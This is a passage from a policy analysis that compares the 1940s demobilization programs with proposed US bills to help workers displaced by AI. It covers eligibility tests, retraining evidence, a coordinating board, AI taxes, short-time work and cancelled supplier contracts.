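The nine million veterans who claimed benefits were about 14 percent of the 1945 labor force. The same share today would be about 24 million people, and their benefits would cost roughly $260 billion over several years. The cost would reach that level only if AI displaced workers on the scale of demobilization.

Solon and Gramm object in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that past safety nets failed and that new ones could idle millions of workers. The readjustment allowance is mildly reassuring on the second point, because the average veteran used less than half of the maximum. But jobs were plentiful in 1946, and people might stay on a benefit longer when jobs are scarce. *Resilient by Design* argues that the danger of discouraging work matters less if jobs are scarce throughout the economy, because there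 would be less work for people to take.

### Benefits without proof of cause

If Congress limited a benefit to people displaced by AI, each applicant would have to prove that AI caused the job loss. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 for people who lost their jobs because of imports, had a similar requirement. According to Jacob Leibenluft's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), written for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, workers at first had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. Over more than six years they filed 26 applications, and officials approved none.

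In 1974 Congress loosened the eligibility test for Trade Adjustment Assistance and required a decision within 60 days. About 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981, though the test still left much to officials' judgment. They approved 81 percent of claims in 1980 but fewer than 15 percent in 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration took a harder line. The program lapsed in 2022 and now serves only people it had already accepted.

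The program also reached few of the people it was meant for. Leibenluft cites an estimate by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that competition from China cost as many as two million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006 the program covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Trade was probably an easier case than AI, because customs records show which products are imported and in what quantities, while no similar record shows which tasks a firm has handed to software.

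Broken promises also had political effects. Yotam Margalit, a political scientist, found that in the 2004 election, job losses to foreign competition reduced the incumbent party's vote more in areas where officials had turned down a larger share of workers who applied for help.

Congress can avoid having to test whether AI caused each job loss by giving the benefit to everyone in an easily identified group, as it did with veterans in 1944. The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, uses a looser version of this idea. Workers would not have to show that AI was the sole or primary cause of the disruption. The Secretary of Labor would instead use data such as unemployment claims, wage records and entry-level hiring to decide which groups to prioritize. These could include recent graduates, people whose hours or earnings have dropped, and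 workers in occupations exposed to AI. Wyden's transition wages, by contrast, are for people displaced by technological change, so officials would need some test of cause.

The drawback of covering a broad group is that the government pays many people whom AI has not affected. The payroll data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues imply that AI accounts for fewer than two million missing jobs, even if it caused the entire gap. If each missing job meant one more unemployed person, AI would account for at most 28 percent of the 7.1 million people unemployed in October 2026. A benefit for all the unemployed would then support about three and a half people for each one displaced by AI. The others would cost less per person than the displaced workers if they found work sooner and drew the benefit for fewer weeks.

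Whether the extra spending counts as waste depends on the program's purpose. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* sets the goal of reducing the harm of job loss, whatever the cause. Leibenluft adds that it would be perverse to give generous help to a well-paid professional displaced by AI and much less to a low-wage worker who lost a job for another reason. He would make most of the support universal and add targeted help only for people who face unusual obstacles.

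Covering a narrower group, such as everyone laid off from a list of exposed occupations, would cost less but create arbitrary boundaries. A firm might replace its copywriters with AI and then dismiss their manager, whose occupation might not be on the list.

A universal benefit is harder to pass, as the defeat of better unemployment pay for civilians in 1944 and 1945 showed.

### Retraining

The GI Bill's education benefit could grow quickly because it paid for veterans to attend any approved school they chose and because Congress did not cap the number of students.

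Warner's bill, introduced on July 21, 2026, according to the U.S. Senate, comes nearest to this with its individual training accounts. Local workforce agencies would pay approved providers for workers' courses. To be approved, a provider would have to supply evidence on completion, employment, earnings, cost and local demand for the skill. Congress imposed no such test in 1944, which let many poor trade schools take part.

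In other respects the bill is much weaker than the GI Bill. It gives nobody a right to a course, because the Secretary of Labor decides how much of the fund goes to training. Congress would also have to approve the spending through regular appropriations. In a separate program for degrees and credentials in fields with strong demand, students would pay a third of the cost when they enrolled and another third if they did not finish. Someone who left a $9,000 course halfway through to take a job would pay $6,000 in total. Under the GI Bill, a veteran on a course within the $500 limit paid nothing and could leave for work without a penalty.

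The bill would need to guarantee everyone in the groups it names a place on a course, and enough income to live on during it, to absorb people as the GI Bill did. It provides for help with housing, child care, transport and health benefits, but the Secretary would decide what to offer. Wyden's bill would provide that income, so the two proposals would work better together.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, has proposed taxing large technology companies to pay for similar help. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026), a collection of supporters' statements, describes an AI Horizon Fund that would draw on this tax. The bill covers job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. This paid work resembles the GI Bill's on-the-job training, which some employers abused. The heads of two large unions, the Teamsters and the American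 Federation of Teachers, are among the bill's backers.

Private money is available too, on a smaller scale. Gina Raimondo, a former Secretary of Commerce who also supports Kelly's bill, has raised $500 million for Raise Us, which helps workers through the transition to AI, according to Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*. At $10,000 a person, that would be enough to train 50,000 people. The GI Bill spent about $14.5 billion on education, before adjusting for inflation.

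### Whether retraining works

Evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance provide the best American evidence on retraining people whose jobs have disappeared, though Leibenluft's review shows that the results depend heavily on the method. A 2012 study by the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed people who had not taken part. It found that after four years participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but had lost income overall because they had spent so long out of work while training. Mathematica estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant.

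The economist Benjamin Hyman reached the opposite conclusion in 2018. He compared workers whose applications went to lenient government investigators with workers in the same industry whose applications went to strict ones, who approved far fewer. Investigators were assigned largely by luck, so the two groups should have been alike in other respects. Hyman found that workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in earnings during the course and earned about $50,000 more over ten years. In states with short courses, the advantage faded over time.

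The two studies disagree partly because they differ in length. A four-year study includes all of the lost earnings but only some of the later gains, and Mathematica's covered the Great Recession, when few employers were hiring. Hyman's method also better accounts for the possibility that people who chose to retrain had worse prospects to begin with. His result deserves more weight, but it applies to people whose approval depended on which investigator they got, and they may differ from the average displaced worker.

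Wage insurance has a better record for older workers. It pays people who take a lower-paid job part of the difference in wages. Under a scheme that covered half the loss, a war worker whose weekly pay fell from $66.70 to $46.01, the averages in the government's survey of 1945 and 1946, would have received about $10 a week on top of the new wage. Congress added wage insurance to Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers over 50, with a limit of $10,000.

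Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below the age limit for wage insurance. They found that it raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percent in the first two years, and that participants earned $18,000 more over four years. The government got back more in revenue than it spent. These results may not hold for younger workers. The Earnings Supplement Project, a randomized experiment in Canada in the 1990s, offered wage insurance to displaced workers of all ages, and Bloom and colleagues (1999) found only small, temporary effects on employment. Warner's bill would fund wage insurance only as one possible pilot project.

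These studies all concern workers who moved into occupations that still needed people. Someone who retrains from bookkeeping to another office job might find AI doing that work too by the end of the course. Long courses, which gave the most durable gains in Hyman's study, are also the riskiest if AI is changing quickly. On-the-job training for an existing vacancy reduces that risk because the trainee's work exists from the first day.

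### A coordinating office

The Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion could tell any executive agency what to do about reconversion. Warner's bill would create a National Workforce Transition Board with far less authority.

| | OWMR (1944) | Warner's board |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Reported to the president | Inside the Department of Labor |
| Leadership | One director | Secretary of Labor, with members from business, labor, government and education |
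| Orders to agencies | Yes | No |
| Settling disputes between agencies | Yes | No |
| Reports | Quarterly, to the president and Congress | Yearly, to three cabinet secretaries and the public |
| Duration | Until June 1947 | Five years |

The board would assess how AI is affecting jobs, forecast which skills employers will need and recommend how to divide the fund. This makes it closer to the Council of Economic Advisers, which can advise but not give orders. The proposed Economy of the Future Commission would probably have no more power. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research organization GovAI, reviewed the bill to create the commission and five others from the year to March 2026. It found that the bills' two priorities were better data and support for training, neither of which requires a commission that can give orders.

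A new reconversion office with the powers of its 1944 predecessor would still have much less to direct, because the federal government now has few ways to influence private hiring, and the states run unemployment insurance and most public employment offices.

The most useful OWMR practice to revive today would be requiring every agency to submit a plan. A president could do this by executive order, as Roosevelt did with parts of the Baruch-Hancock report. The Department of Labor would have to explain how states would handle three times as many unemployment claims, and the Department of Education how many extra students colleges and trade schools could take. The Pentagon and other large buyers would have to identify purchases they could bring forward. One official would need the authority to reject poor plans and settle conflicts between agencies, which Warner's board would not have.

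### Attributing layoffs to AI

In 1945 the government knew which contracts it was cancelling and on what day, so it could warn employment offices in the affected towns. Several bills are meant to give it similar information about job losses from AI. The PREPARE Act, which two Republican and two Democratic senators support, would track layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor and improve official forecasts of how automation will affect occupations. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and colleagues have proposed that large employers and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

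GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify in advance the workers whom it will displace. A company might install an AI system, lose a customer and dismiss 50 people in the same month, leaving the cause of the layoffs unclear. Managers could also blame AI to make ordinary cost cuts look modern, or avoid mentioning it if reporting it led to taxes or bad publicity. Even honest reports would leave out the jobs that firms stop filling, which account for most of the change so far.

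A more promising idea in Warner's bill is to give grants to states that add job titles, hours worked and job locations to the wage records they already collect for unemployment insurance. Analysts could then see where hours were falling in particular occupations without asking anyone why, and could follow the same people into their next job to see what it paid. The bill sets aside $3 million to study gaps in the data, with first results due within 90 days and a plan within a year. Better records would be useful even if AI had little effect on jobs, because officials know too little about what happens to displaced workers, whatever the cause.

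### Taxes on AI companies

Congress funded reconversion without a dedicated tax. While military spending was collapsing, it paid for the GI Bill out of general revenue and cut taxes. Several of the current bills instead tie help for workers to a tax on AI.

Warner would stop companies from using bonus depreciation for AI data centers. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable profit immediately instead of over several years. If a company spends $10 billion on servers and pays tax at 21 percent, an immediate deduction saves it $2.1 billion in the first year. Under the ordinary five-year schedule it can deduct 20 percent in the first year, which saves $0.42 billion, so the government collects $1.68 billion more that year. The government then collects $1.68 billion less over the following years, as the company takes the remaining deductions.

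The bill would transfer each year's net gain to the training fund. If companies spent a steady $10 billion a year on servers, the gain would shrink as the delayed deductions came through:

| Year | Net gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1.68 billion |
| 2 | $1.01 billion |
| 3 | $0.60 billion |
| 4 | $0.36 billion |
| 5 | $0.12 billion |

The fund would keep a large income only if spending on data centers grew every year. If that spending collapsed, perhaps in a recession, that income would disappear just as more people needed training. This calculation leaves out the bill's separate rule for leased data centers, which might raise more.

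A House bill by Jacobs, Greg Casar of Texas and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina would tax the use of AI more directly (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Tokens are the small units of text that an AI model reads and produces, and companies usually charge customers by the token. Large AI companies would pay the higher of 2 percent of the value of their tokens and 3 percent of their revenue from AI services. Both rates would rise automatically if unemployment exceeded 5 percent. The money would create jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

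At the starting rate, the tax would raise $3 billion for every $100 billion of AI revenue. If a job cost $75,000 a year in pay and materials, that would pay for 40,000 jobs. Offsetting unemployment on the scale Amodei has warned of would require much higher rates or a far larger industry.

Tax rates that rise with unemployment are unusual because they work against the automatic stabilizers. The bill could still support the economy if the government spent the money immediately on jobs. It would also make AI more expensive to use when jobs were scarce, which might slow the replacement of workers. But the tax would also increase if unemployment rose because of a banking crisis or a war rather than AI.

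Wyden would levy an excise tax on data center operators and remove several of their tax breaks, including some research credits. He announced both alongside his unemployment bill, in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, goes furthest, proposing a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies.

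A special tax may make these programs easier to defend politically, but it makes workers' benefits depend on how well one industry does, a problem the GI Bill did not have. Congress could instead pay the benefits out of general revenue and use an AI tax to recover the cost over time.

### Keeping workers on the payroll

The wartime profits tax made it cheap for companies to keep workers while their plants converted. The nearest modern equivalent is short-time work, which Germany calls *Kurzarbeit*. An employer cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some workers, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. A firm with 100 workers and 20 percent less work could put everyone on a four-day week. If the government replaced half of the lost pay, each worker would receive 90 percent of their normal wage.

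AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* credits the German program with helping to prevent a rise in unemployment during the 2008 financial crisis. Wyden's bill has a section on the American version, short-time compensation. Like the wartime tax, it suits firms that expect to need their workers again soon. It would give a company time to move staff to new tasks, but would only delay layoffs if AI had permanently taken over the work.

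Two other proposals would reward employers for moving people to new work. Warner's grants would go to firms that signed agreements to meet targets for keeping or moving workers, follow rules on their pay and return misused money. The AI Workforce Training Act, by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give companies a tax credit for 30 percent of their spending on AI training, up to $2,500 a year for each employee. Both proposals concern people already on the payroll, so neither would stop a firm from hiring fewer beginners.

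### Contract settlement in an AI bust

None of these sponsors or researchers proposes a version of the Contract Settlement Act, so what follows is inference. Firms that replace workers with AI do not need compensation. But the AI industry has placed very large orders for computing equipment and buildings, and if it suddenly cancelled them, its suppliers would be in much the same position as war contractors in August 1945. Electrical firms, builders and makers of cooling equipment would have half-finished work, unpaid bills and no immediate customer.

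Cancelled war contracts differ from an AI company's cancelled orders mainly in who owes the money. Because the federal government was the buyer in 1944 and could always pay, the Contract Settlement Act could promise contractors 90 percent of certain costs within weeks, and banks that lent against their claims faced little risk. A private AI company cancels under the terms of its own contracts, and if it goes bankrupt, its suppliers wait with the other creditors. A government guarantee on loans to those suppliers would expose taxpayers to the AI company's failure and might encourage careless lending beforehand.

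Some of the 1944 rules could still work in private contracts:

- a standard clause that sets out what the buyer owes if it cancels, in the contracts of subcontractors as well as main suppliers
- payment of most of the undisputed amount within 30 days, with the rest to follow after negotiation
- a deadline for the buyer to remove its equipment from a supplier's premises

Companies could adopt these terms now, while suppliers are in demand and can insist on them. Congress could require them wherever the government is the final customer, as it is for some military computing. To go further, it could prepare a loan guarantee for smaller suppliers only, covering perhaps half of each loan so that banks would still check borrowers carefully.

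Such rules would address job losses from the end of an AI boom, which is a different problem from AI displacement, but the two could occur together. A collapse in AI investment could start a recession in which other firms cut staff and used existing AI to do the work. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation occur in the first year of recessions.

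### What to prepare and what depends on a boom

Planners can do much of the preparation whether or not large job losses come. Anthropic, whose chief executive made the best-known forecast of mass unemployment, says in its policy proposals that the aim should be to "buy time" for workers, firms and governments to adapt. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of displacement does not justify waiting. The harder problem is that several of the measures work only if employers are hiring.

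| Measure | What the government can prepare now | Does it work without a boom? |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment pay | Triggers, eligibility rules and payment systems | Yes |
| Coordinating office | Plans from each agency | Yes, if Congress has funded programs to coordinate |
| Public jobs | Designs, sites and money for projects | Yes |
| Retraining | Approved courses and spare places | Partly, because trainees need vacancies at the end |
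| Wage insurance | Rates and claim procedures | No, because it pays only people who find work |
| Short-time work | Agreements between states and employers | Only if the work comes back |
| Loans to suppliers | Standard contract terms | Only if suppliers can find other customers |

Automatic triggers have the advantage of responding to actual unemployment figures, whereas the original Full Employment Bill of 1945 relied on forecasts. A trigger would have stayed off in 1946, and Congress would not have had to decide which economists to believe. The weakness of triggers is that they react only after people have lost their jobs, so the systems behind them must be able to expand within weeks.

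Public jobs are the one measure that could partly replace a boom. In 1944 Congress supported only surveys and blueprints, but a modern version could release money for construction or care work on the same trigger as unemployment pay. Casar's bill comes close, though its trigger raises the tax rate and does not guarantee that work will be ready to start. Care and construction are also good choices because people still do most of the work by hand.

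Decontrol has no real equivalent today, because no comparable set of federal limits is holding back hiring. State licensing rules come closest, since they can keep a displaced worker out of a new occupation for months. Warner's bill would allow pilot projects on those rules.

*Resilient by Design* proposes preparing two systems because it is uncertain how long AI unemployment would last. If AI raises unemployment only temporarily, the first would extend unemployment benefits and add retraining and wage insurance to help people into other jobs. If work became permanently scarce, the second would guarantee people an income, with less emphasis on finding a job. Only the first has a precedent in reconversion. The veterans' allowance ended after 52 weeks because Congress expected work to be available by then, and for most veterans it was.
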